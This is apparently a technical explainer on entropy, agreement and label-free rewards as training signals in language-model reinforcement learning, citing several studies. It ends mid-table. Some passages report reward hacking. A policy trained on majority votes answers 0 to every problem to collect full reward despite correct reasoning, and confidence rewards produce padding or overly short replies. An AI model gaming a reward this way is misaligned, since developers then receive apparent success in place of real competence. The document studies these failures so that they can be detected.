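Suppose a policy completes "17 × 3 =" and gives 51 a probability of 0.98, and 41 and 54 a probability of 0.01 each (treating each number as one token). The entropy is

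$$-0.98\ln 0.98 - 2 \times 0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.020 + 0.092 = 0.112$$

If the policy instead gives 41 a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the entropy is still 0.112, because the formula uses the same three probabilities and doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

Entropy could still be informative if policies tended to be more confident when they were right. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, the model generally gave its correct responses a higher probability per token than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Penalising entropy made the model more overconfident, and rewarding entropy made it less so. Confidence is therefore a poorer guide to correctness late in a run, when entropy is lowest.

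### Why entropy falls as reward rises

Suppose a policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1 and the entropy is 0.50. If an update doubles the odds of the right answer, entropy falls to 0.35. But if the right answer starts at 0.2, doubling its odds raises entropy to 0.64. Further doublings raise entropy until the two answers are equally likely, then lower it.

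Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for a simplified policy in which every action's score can change independently. Under an idealised update called natural policy gradient, with a small step size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the ones with high advantages. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was largest early on and on the prompts that the model answered most accurately. Most of the normal decline therefore seems to come from a policy becoming surer of answers it already favoured.

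*What Broke & Why* explains that a sharper policy explores less, so it finds fewer new successes and reinforces a narrower set of behaviours, which sharpens it further. An early rise in entropy isn't necessarily a fault. In the idealised model in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, entropy rises before it falls exactly when the better strategies tend to start out less likely.

Entropy also depends on the training settings. The usual clipping rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one update, so a token at 0.5 can reach 0.6 but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. When Jin and colleagues relaxed the upper limit to 28%, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. One explanation, from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), is that under GRPO, updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh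 those that raise it, and the looser limit preserves more of the updates that raise it.

Reusing each batch for more updates also makes entropy fall faster under the standard limits. In Jin and colleagues' runs, this raised training reward, but average accuracy on the mathematics test sets improved by less than one percentage point and pass@64 fell. A faster fall in entropy and a higher reward can therefore occur with almost no gain in competence.

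Entropy can even fall when the reward contains no information about the task. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The covariance formula predicts no change on average, because random advantages are unrelated to the responses, but it leaves out clipping and higher-order effects.

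### The fit between entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve relates validation accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Cui and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each model and task. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. At zero entropy the formula gives $R = b - a$, which they interpret as a ceiling on performance.

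Suppose entropy falls from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Then $e^H$ falls from 1.207 to 1.073, and it would be 1 at zero entropy. According to the fit, the run has already made $(1.207 - 1.073)/(1.207 - 1) = 65\%$ of the gain available from its starting point, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

The best evidence for the fit is that it predicts later results from early ones. Using only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. The close match to complete runs is weaker evidence, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly and then level off, so many two-parameter curves would probably fit well. At low entropy, $e^H$ is close to $1+H$, and a straight line would put the example run at 63% instead of 65%.

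*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives the curve some theoretical support. It treats the policy as a mixture of solution strategies and derives the more general relationship

$$b - R \approx a\,e^{H/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how common nearly optimal strategies are. Cui and colleagues' formula is the case $\kappa = 1$, and a developer can estimate $\kappa$ by plotting $\log(b-R)$ against $H$ and taking the inverse of the slope. However, the derivation covers only an intermediate stage of training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* credits concurrent work with showing that the relationship near the end is not exponential. The predicted ceiling comes from extrapolating to zero entropy, which is exactly where the formula is least trustworthy.

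Jin and colleagues then showed that accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. The fit applies only to runs without such a bonus, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it means the ceiling isn't a fixed property of the model.

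Jin and colleagues also measured the Spearman correlation between entropy and scores across benchmarks. Spearman correlation compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1. If a single run followed the fit exactly, its entropy would have a correlation of −1 with average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
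| MATH-500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

Only the code benchmark comes close to −1, even though all the training data was mathematics. Higher entropy went with higher pass@64 on every mathematics benchmark, as expected if varied attempts find more of the rare solutions.

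Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship they found may not be universal, because studies using other starting models or data from other policies found different entropy patterns. The fit is most useful for forecasting when a run's accuracy will level off under the same settings. It can't confirm that a policy is competent, because $R$ already comes from a validation set with correct answers, which a developer can use to measure accuracy directly.

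### Healthy decline, collapse and explosion

Several studies link a rapid early fall in entropy to worse results. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that faster entropy collapse generally went with poorer test performance in models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Reusing data for several updates sped up the collapse and usually lowered test scores, while adjusting the entropy bonus to keep entropy above a target raised them. This is reasonable evidence that premature collapse is harmful, but reusing data can also harm a model in other ways, so entropy may not explain all of the difference.

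Entropy can be too high. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often causes an entropy explosion, in which the model writes incoherent text. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports entropy explosions in three runs under one training rule. Their entropy at step 50 was between 4.4 and 5.5, equivalent to choosing evenly among 85 to 250 tokens at every position. Held-out accuracy fell from between 26% and 30% to zero. Under another rule, three runs had entropy of about 0.07 at step 100 and a final accuracy between 61% and 69%.

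The example run also ended at 0.070, so its final value alone is no reason for alarm. There is no obvious safe level to aim for, either. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* found that methods that kept entropy moderate still performed much worse than its own method, which shapes how entropy changes over time. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports gains from schedules that make entropy rise and then fall, or oscillate as it declines.

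A developer therefore needs a second signal to decide whether a decline is a problem. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, proposed such a rule in October 2026 for agents that search the web and examine images over as many as 75 turns. They declare a collapse only if entropy falls while the outcome reward stays flat:

$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

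Here $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are moving averages of entropy and answer score at update $u$, over a window of $w$ updates, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are tolerances. Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. The answer score excludes bonuses and penalties for behaviour such as repeated searches, because changes in those could hide a plateau or create a false one.

If the answer score in the example run climbed from 0.55 to 0.80 while entropy fell, the rule would classify the decline as healthy. If the score stopped at 0.62 after 100 steps and entropy kept falling, the rule would flag a collapse, provided the drop within each window exceeded $\delta_H$. A fall of 0.118 spread evenly over 250 steps is only about 0.024 per 50 steps, so with 50-step windows, the rule would miss it if $\delta_H$ were larger than that.

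When the rule fires, Tang and colleagues restore the last checkpoint from before the collapse, strengthen the entropy bonus and lower the learning rate. In their main run they resumed from step 20. Entropy then recovered, and validation performance rose above that of the original continuation. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single rescue. The final validation score of 42.3% was also measured with a limit of 75 tool turns, while the paper's benchmark table gives 35.7% with a limit of 50, so part of any apparent gain could come from the higher limit.

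The rule detects stalled exploration, which is different from incompetence. A policy that has learned all it can from its training tasks may also grow more confident while its score stays flat, so the rule can flag a successful policy. The rule can also miss a policy that has found a flaw in the grader, because its entropy may fall while its reward rises, a pattern the rule would classify as healthy.

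### Varied reasoning that ignores the prompt

Stable entropy can also be misleading. In *RAGEN-2*, a successor to the RAGEN study, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe "template collapse", in which an agent's reasoning stays varied but stops depending on the problem. For example, an agent might have several ways of saying that it will consider the layout and move carefully, and use them on every puzzle.

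Let $X$ be everything the model has in its context before it reasons, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity splits the total variety of reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures variety among attempts at the same prompt, and the entropy in a training log approximates it. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it.

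Suppose a batch has four equally common prompts, and the policy chooses evenly between two pieces of reasoning for each. If each prompt has its own two pieces, there are eight in total, so $H(Z) = \ln 8 = 2.08$. The conditional entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, and the mutual information is the remaining 1.39. If the policy uses the same two generic pieces for all four prompts, $H(Z)$ falls to 0.69 and the mutual information to zero. The conditional entropy is 0.69 in both cases, so the training log would look the same.

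The two quantities define four conditions:

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Varied within a prompt | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Nearly fixed within a prompt | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Computing mutual information exactly for long texts is impractical, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test:

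1. Take a batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ reasoning traces for each.
2. Use the policy to calculate the probability of every trace under every prompt in the batch, including the prompts that didn't produce it.
3. For each trace, pick the prompt that makes it most probable.
4. Record the share of traces for which this is the prompt they came from.

If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the test does no better than chance, which is $1/P$ for $P$ prompts (12.5% for 8 and 1.6% for 64). The test doesn't need a second model or correct answers.

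A continuous version compares a trace's log probability under its own prompt with the log of its average probability across all prompts in the batch. The difference approaches zero under template collapse. Before any adjustment for length, it can't exceed $\ln P$ for a batch of $P$ prompts, or 2.08 for 8 prompts, so values are comparable only between batches with the same number of prompts.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 8 prompts per step, with 16 attempts at each. In runs without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell before task performance did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Checking the output format didn't help either, because some runs with nearly perfect formatting had low mutual information.

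### Signal and noise

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to low reward variance. As with unanimous groups, similar rewards leave the policy little to learn from, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still apply the same kind of pressure to every prompt. The study divides the update into

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{signal}} + g_{\text{task-noise}} + g_{\text{reg}}$$

where the terms come from meaningful reward differences, random variation in sampling and the environment, and the penalties and bonuses. For unnormalised advantages, the combined size of the first two terms is at most a constant times the standard deviation of reward within the prompt. As that standard deviation approaches zero, only $g_{\text{reg}}$ remains. An entropy bonus can then keep the wording varied while the link between prompt and reasoning weakens.

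Wang, Gui and colleagues measured these parts of the update by sorting prompts into six groups by reward variance. The part due to reward grew with variance, while the part due to penalties and bonuses stayed flat. They then trained four agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each with a different quarter of the prompts.

| Prompts used | Success rate | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
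| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose which prompts each agent learned from. It supports the claim that low-variance prompts teach less and weaken the link to the input. But high-variance prompts also tend to be neither trivial nor hopeless for the policy, which could make them more useful for other reasons. The account also applies less directly to a run with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, where $g_{\text{reg}}$ is absent.

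Their remedy, as in the first RAGEN study, is to update only on the prompts with the most reward variance. With PPO, this raised the best Sokoban success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. But with GRPO, success on Frozen Lake fell by 3 points. Results also seem to vary a lot between runs, since the paper's other tables list 23.6% and 38% for filtered Sokoban training at what appear to be the same settings.

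### How strong is a correlation of 0.39?

Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filtering strengths, the best mutual-information measure had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Wang, Gui and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the better monitor and that entropy is misleading, since higher entropy went with slightly lower success.

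A correlation of 0.39 is modest. If mutual information and performance are roughly normally distributed, the run with higher mutual information performs better in about 63% of random pairs. Picking the run with lower entropy works about 54–55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The uncertainty in a correlation depends on the number of independent runs. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.39 from 20 runs has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.71, and about 26 runs are needed for the interval to exclude zero. For a correlation of −0.14, nearly 200 runs are needed. Unless the comparison included that many, the entropy result is better described as showing no clear relationship than as misleading.

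Filtering raised both mutual information and success, so some of the correlation between them across the pooled runs could reflect which runs used strong filtering. Mutual information might therefore be less useful to a developer watching a single run with fixed settings.

Some of the study's own Sokoban results break the pattern:

| Training variant | Retrieval accuracy | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
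| No filter | 0.54 | 17% |
| Filter by reward variance (top-p, 0.9) | 0.84 | 38% |
| Filter by reward variance (min-p, 0.2) | 0.36 | 45% |
| Filter by response length | 0.91 | 16% |

The variant with the highest retrieval accuracy had the lowest success rate and later collapsed, while the most successful variant had the lowest retrieval accuracy. Reasoning can depend heavily on the prompt and still be poor. A policy that copied details from each prompt before guessing would do well on the retrieval test, and so would the lister from the train puzzle if it wrote each train's label in its reasoning.

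Retrieval accuracy is therefore most informative when it is low. Accuracy near chance is good evidence that the written reasoning doesn't depend on the problem, which average entropy can't show. High accuracy rules out generic templates, but the policy could still be relying on recall or reward hacking.

### Tool-using runs

Averages can hide even more when an agent uses tools, because a few tokens determine what happens next. In a long search task, an early choice settles which person the agent investigates or which source it trusts. Tang and colleagues argue that a small drop in entropy at individual actions can therefore cause a much larger loss of variety across whole searches.

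Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens in an episode and makes 50 tool choices, each a single token with two equally likely options. If all 50 choices become certain and nothing else changes, the agent goes from $2^{50}$ possible sequences of tool choices to one, but average entropy per token falls by only $50 \times 0.69 / 10{,}000 \approx 0.0035$. For a run that started at 0.188, that is a drop of less than 2%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

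Average entropy can reveal the problem, as it did in Tang and colleagues' own run, where it fell sharply. But an agent's entropy is easier to interpret if the log separates the tokens that choose a tool or write a query from the rest of the text. Counting tool calls separately for correct and incorrect attempts also helps. In that run, incorrect attempts used more tool calls on average at every step plotted, which an entropy curve would not show.

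## Reading agreement across sampled answers

Average entropy covers every token a policy writes, so it changes with the wording as well as the substance. Agreement, the share of a group's rollouts that give its most common answer, depends only on the final answers. Agreement needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for problems nobody has solved yet, and several recent training methods use it as the reward.

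### When agreement tracks correctness

A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so if a policy's errors are independent, they are spread over many different answers, while its correct rollouts all agree. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. In 16 rollouts, the right answer appears about six times and each wrong answer about once, so the most common answer is very likely correct even though most rollouts are wrong. Since 2022, researchers have used this to improve test-time accuracy by sampling many answers and keeping the most common one, a method called self-consistency or majority voting.

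The method fails when errors share a cause. If the policy still gives the right answer 40% of the time but makes the same algebra mistake in 50% of its attempts, the vote will usually pick the wrong answer. Agreement is about 0.5, higher than in the first example, and drawing more samples makes the wrong result more certain.

Both situations are common. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base. The most common answer was right on 75% of the MATH-500 problems, but it was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest ones. Agreement is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where developers most want a substitute for an answer key.

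Small groups also inflate agreement. A policy that guesses at random on four-option questions has an average agreement of 0.44 in groups of eight, because some option usually gets more than a quarter of the votes by chance.

Even when an answer key is available, agreement provides information that the pass rate does not. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, the reward variance is zero whatever the answers are. Eight different answers suggest that the policy has no consistent approach to the problem, whereas eight identical answers suggest a systematic error, in which case more sampling is unlikely to produce the right answer.

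### Measuring agreement and rewarding it

In ordinary RLVR, the grader rewards correct answers, and agreement rises as a by-product. Majority-vote training, which test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) popularized in 2025, has no answer key. It treats the group's most common answer as correct and gives every rollout that matches it a reward of 1. Mean reward then equals agreement, so training raises agreement directly. A rise in agreement is therefore weak evidence of competence, because it would happen whether or not the answers were improving.

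*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares voting-based and true-label training for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems. Agreement rose much faster under voting, but accuracy did not. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement reached its ceiling. This is expected because unanimous groups provide no learning signal.

The final accuracies were 22% with voting and 63% with true labels. That gap overstates the disadvantage of voting, since both runs trained on the test problems and the run with true labels could memorise the answers. Comparing the agreement curves avoids this problem and shows that the same level of agreement can mean different things in two runs of the same model.

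### How voting sharpens a policy

In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority-vote training converges to. Their analysis starts from the usual objective, which trades reward against distance from a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged, so $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

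$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The voting reward is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The optimum therefore multiplies the weight of every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$ of the probability, its new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

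If the share is 0.40 and $\beta = 1$, the odds are 0.67. Multiplying them by $e \approx 2.72$ gives odds of 1.81, or a share of 0.64. If the new policy becomes the reference and the process repeats, the odds rise to 4.93 and the share to 0.83.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If the majority answer is wrong and the right answer starts with a share of 0.35, the same two rounds cut the right answer's share to 0.10. He et al. call this process sharpening because it increases the share of whichever answer the policy already gave most often.

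They also prove that the majority share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The final policy gives only the majority answer but keeps the original mix of ways to reach it. To check this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority share rose from 13% at step 1 to 39% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50. The other three behaved similarly, and the majority answer never changed.

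The formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed. A real update goes only part of the way to the optimum, and most of the study's runs had no KL penalty, so there was no $\beta$ to put into the formula. The assumption of a stable majority is also much safer with 1,024 votes than with the eight used in the main runs.

### Early gains and later collapse

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, using voting rewards matched or beat using true labels on three competition benchmarks. Later, the voting reward kept rising, but validation accuracy fell and the voted rewards matched the true rewards less and less often.

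The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. These choices changed when the decline began, but it eventually occurred under nearly every setting. When they combined all the settings that had helped, the run still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

A more extreme test shows that a policy's answers can agree completely without being correct. He et al. took one set of votes on 1,024 prompts, kept the resulting rewards fixed, and made 1,024 updates with them. The voting reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

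Over 600 steps, training runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed reward hacking. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held on all three seeds tested. The policy trained on 32 problems also moved about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the policy's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. This would explain why voting has worked best for test-time training, where the model trains on the few dozen questions it has to answer.

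### A policy that answers 0 to everything

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards. Its performance improved temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the policy gave a final answer of 0 regardless of the problem.

In one problem, about preparing a sugar solution, the policy's reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, the reasoning contained the correct formula. Both responses then gave 0 as the final answer. All the rollouts agreed, so each earned the full reward of 1.0.

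The rollouts in a group are sampled independently, so they agree most reliably when the policy gives the same answer to every problem. Once every group is unanimous, the reward can't move the policy away from that answer.

Agreement and reward variance would both make this policy look like one that had mastered its tasks. The retrieval test from *RAGEN-2* would probably miss the problem too, since the written reasoning still depended on the prompt. A developer who logs the majority answer for each prompt would catch it, because a batch of unrelated problems would all have the same majority answer.

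The maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting in both maths and science, but all the other models Rahman and colleagues tested eventually failed.

### Confidence and entropy as rewards

Other label-free methods reward the policy's confidence instead of agreement among its sampled answers. He et al. compared four of these methods with voting, and they failed in different ways.

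The simplest reward uses the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. This favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token response gets a reward of 0.36 and a 100-token response gets 0.006. The policy trained on this reward became confident and gave responses that were far too short.

Two other rewards favor low entropy, averaged over the tokens. One uses the entropy of each next-token distribution, and the other uses the log probability of the tokens written. Averaging removes the bias towards short responses but rewards padding, because once a phrase has appeared several times, its next repetition is nearly certain. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3, adding 300 repeated tokens with almost no entropy lowers the average to about 0.075. Both rewards led to repetitive text.

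The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. In this comparison it was about as stable as voting, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. But self-certainty collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. It collapsed after about 200 steps on the maths-specialised model that did well with voting. Its stability seems to depend heavily on the model and the data.

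Response length is useful to check alongside these rewards, because a rise in confidence together with a sharp change in length suggests that the policy has found one of these shortcuts.

He et al. also used an entropy reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH-500 problems separately, for 100 epochs. In 22 runs, the policy became more confident in its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was right. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was already correct most of the time, so rewarding confidence happened to favor the correct answer.

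Three changes in a sample of only 25 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. The result still fits the sharpening account, and it means that a fall in entropy under these rewards is almost no evidence that a policy has corrected its mistakes.

### The step of collapse as a measure of the starting model

Sharpening helps only when a model's preferences are mostly right, so He and colleagues propose measuring how good those preferences were by the time to collapse. They train a model with majority-vote rewards and record the first step at which reward accuracy, the rate at which voted rewards match true ones, drops below 1%. This can happen only when the policy almost always repeats the same wrong answer to a question, so that nearly every rollout has a voted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

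The test covered seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. The collapse step predicted those gains at least as well as the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, and finding it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with true labels.

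Starting entropy would have been a poor substitute. In a pilot comparison, base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned models from the same families but collapsed sooner.

He et al. say the proposal needs no true labels, but reward accuracy is measured against true labels. A developer without an answer key would have to detect the collapse in another way, for instance by watching for the same answer across unrelated prompts, and He et al. don't test whether this gives the same ranking. Seven models is also a small sample, and their collapse steps form two clusters, one below 25 and one above 110, so a strong correlation could mostly reflect a single difference between the two groups.

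A developer can also use the measure before the real training run to help choose a starting model, but that early measurement can't show whether the policy at the end of the run is competent.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The sharpening account treats each prompt separately, which makes some results hard to explain. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that almost every majority-vote label was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved.

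Wilson and colleagues offered an explanation in October 2026. A training step adds up the gradients from many prompts and applies the total to one set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little influence on the policy's output for its own prompt. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors from different prompts push the weights in the same direction.

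If they don't, they mostly cancel. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ prompts have wrong labels, and let $\rho$ be the average alignment between the correct gradients of different prompts. If the errors are about as large as the correct gradients but share no direction, the sideways part of the update, relative to the update from true labels, has size

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(B-1)\rho}}$$

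Wilson and colleagues measured $\rho \approx 0.022$ on prompts where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct. With 30% of labels wrong, $R$ would be 0.47 for a batch of 16 prompts and 0.21 for 256. But if the errors are as aligned with each other as the correct gradients are, $R$ never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting the true rewards in two ways. One flipped rewards at random, and the other flipped the same share using a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated cosine between each update and the update from the true rewards. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

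| Source of reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, since the two kinds of flip differ only in their pattern. The majority-vote result also held at the start of training for all five Qwen and Llama models tested. In the first training batch for the 4B model, the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 prompts where the majority answer was wrong.

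The benefit extended to problems outside the training set. After 20 steps of voting, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66 hard MATH-500 problems that the base model's majority had gotten wrong. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, and sharpening each problem separately could not produce this improvement.

True labels still produced larger gains. Over the 500 problems, single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points with voting, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from sharpening, in which the model more often gives the answer that was already its most common.

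The two studies also cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues report results up to step 20, while the collapses described above came after hundreds of steps in the larger models' runs and in the most stable settings. Even within nine steps, the errors from different steps shared a small component, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for a random reward. A habit like answering 0 is an error shared by every prompt, so it would not cancel. Voting probably works while a policy's mistakes are specific to each problem and fails once one mistake spreads across problems.

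### When an early leader locks in

Majority-vote training can settle the outcome on an individual question very early. Earlier research found that the right answer can keep a few votes early in training, but after that, training almost never replaces a wrong leading answer. In *The Race Is Decided Early!* (November 2026), Hwang, Park and colleagues derived the probability that each answer wins.

Suppose two answers have similar starting probabilities $p_1 > p_2$. With only eight votes per step, the less likely answer sometimes wins the vote by chance, and each win makes the next one more likely. Let $\zeta_0 = \ln(p_1/p_2)$ be the initial gap. In the simplest case, where each answer's score changes independently, the runner-up wins with probability

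$$\Pr[\text{runner-up wins}] \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution, $\eta$ is the effective step size and $\bar\sigma$ summarises the noise in the votes. If the gap equals $\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma$, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the noise and reduces that chance to 2.3%. Slower training thus makes the initial favourite more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

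In a real network, the answers share weights, so lowering the score of a third answer can also lower the score of one of the two leading answers more than the other. Ignoring this made the simple formula badly wrong. A corrected version adds to $\zeta_0$ a shift computed from the network's gradients before training.

Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on ten-option questions with three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They simulated each run and fixed their predictions before training began. The predictions beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes by 0.057 to 0.084 in Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, even though they had no fitted constants. Their probabilities were not well calibrated, however. In the question sets on which training continued for 300 steps, an answer reached a probability of 0.95 on 1,792 questions, and no other answer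 later overtook it on any of them.

When 64 questions trained together, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question trained alone. Questions that settled early pushed others towards the same letters. This resembles the answer-0 run more than the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues measured, probably because multiple-choice questions share the same few answers.

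The theory covers single-token answers with no written reasoning, so its formulas may not apply to long solutions. Its general lesson about reading logs probably still applies. High agreement late in a voting run mostly reflects which answer pulled ahead early. The starting model's vote shares are more informative, because they show which questions had a clear favourite and which were almost evenly split.

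### Rephrased questions and proof checks

One remedy is to make agreement harder to achieve. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with a rephrased version and uses the majority answer to each as the label for the other. A mistake triggered by particular wording then earns a reward only if it also appears under the other wording. In a second version, the votes come from a slowly updated average of past policies, so the current policy can't immediately change its own labels.

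With Qwen3-8B-Base, rephrasing raised GSM8K accuracy to 93.7%, compared with 89.8% for plain voting and 87.3% for true labels. The gains on harder problems were smaller, and on the 2024 AIME rephrasing scored slightly below voting. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the rephrasing method on three other models in *JURY-RL*. The method's average score over nine benchmarks was higher than plain voting's for one model and slightly lower for the other two.

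Chen and colleagues argue that rephrasing usually delays reward hacking without preventing it, because a shortcut can eventually spread to every version of a question. Answering 0, for example, works equally well however the question is worded. Agreement across rephrasings is probably more useful as a measurement that the developer doesn't train on. If a policy's sampled answers agree on the original wording but not on a paraphrase, they may depend on recall or on a surface cue.

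A stronger remedy uses information from outside the vote. JURY-RL uses voting only to propose an answer. It then translates the problem and that answer into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1. If not, the majority answer gets a small penalty, and the other answers get small rewards or penalties according to how common they are. Each group needs only one check. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

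| Model | Voting | Proof check, no reward if it fails | JURY-RL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
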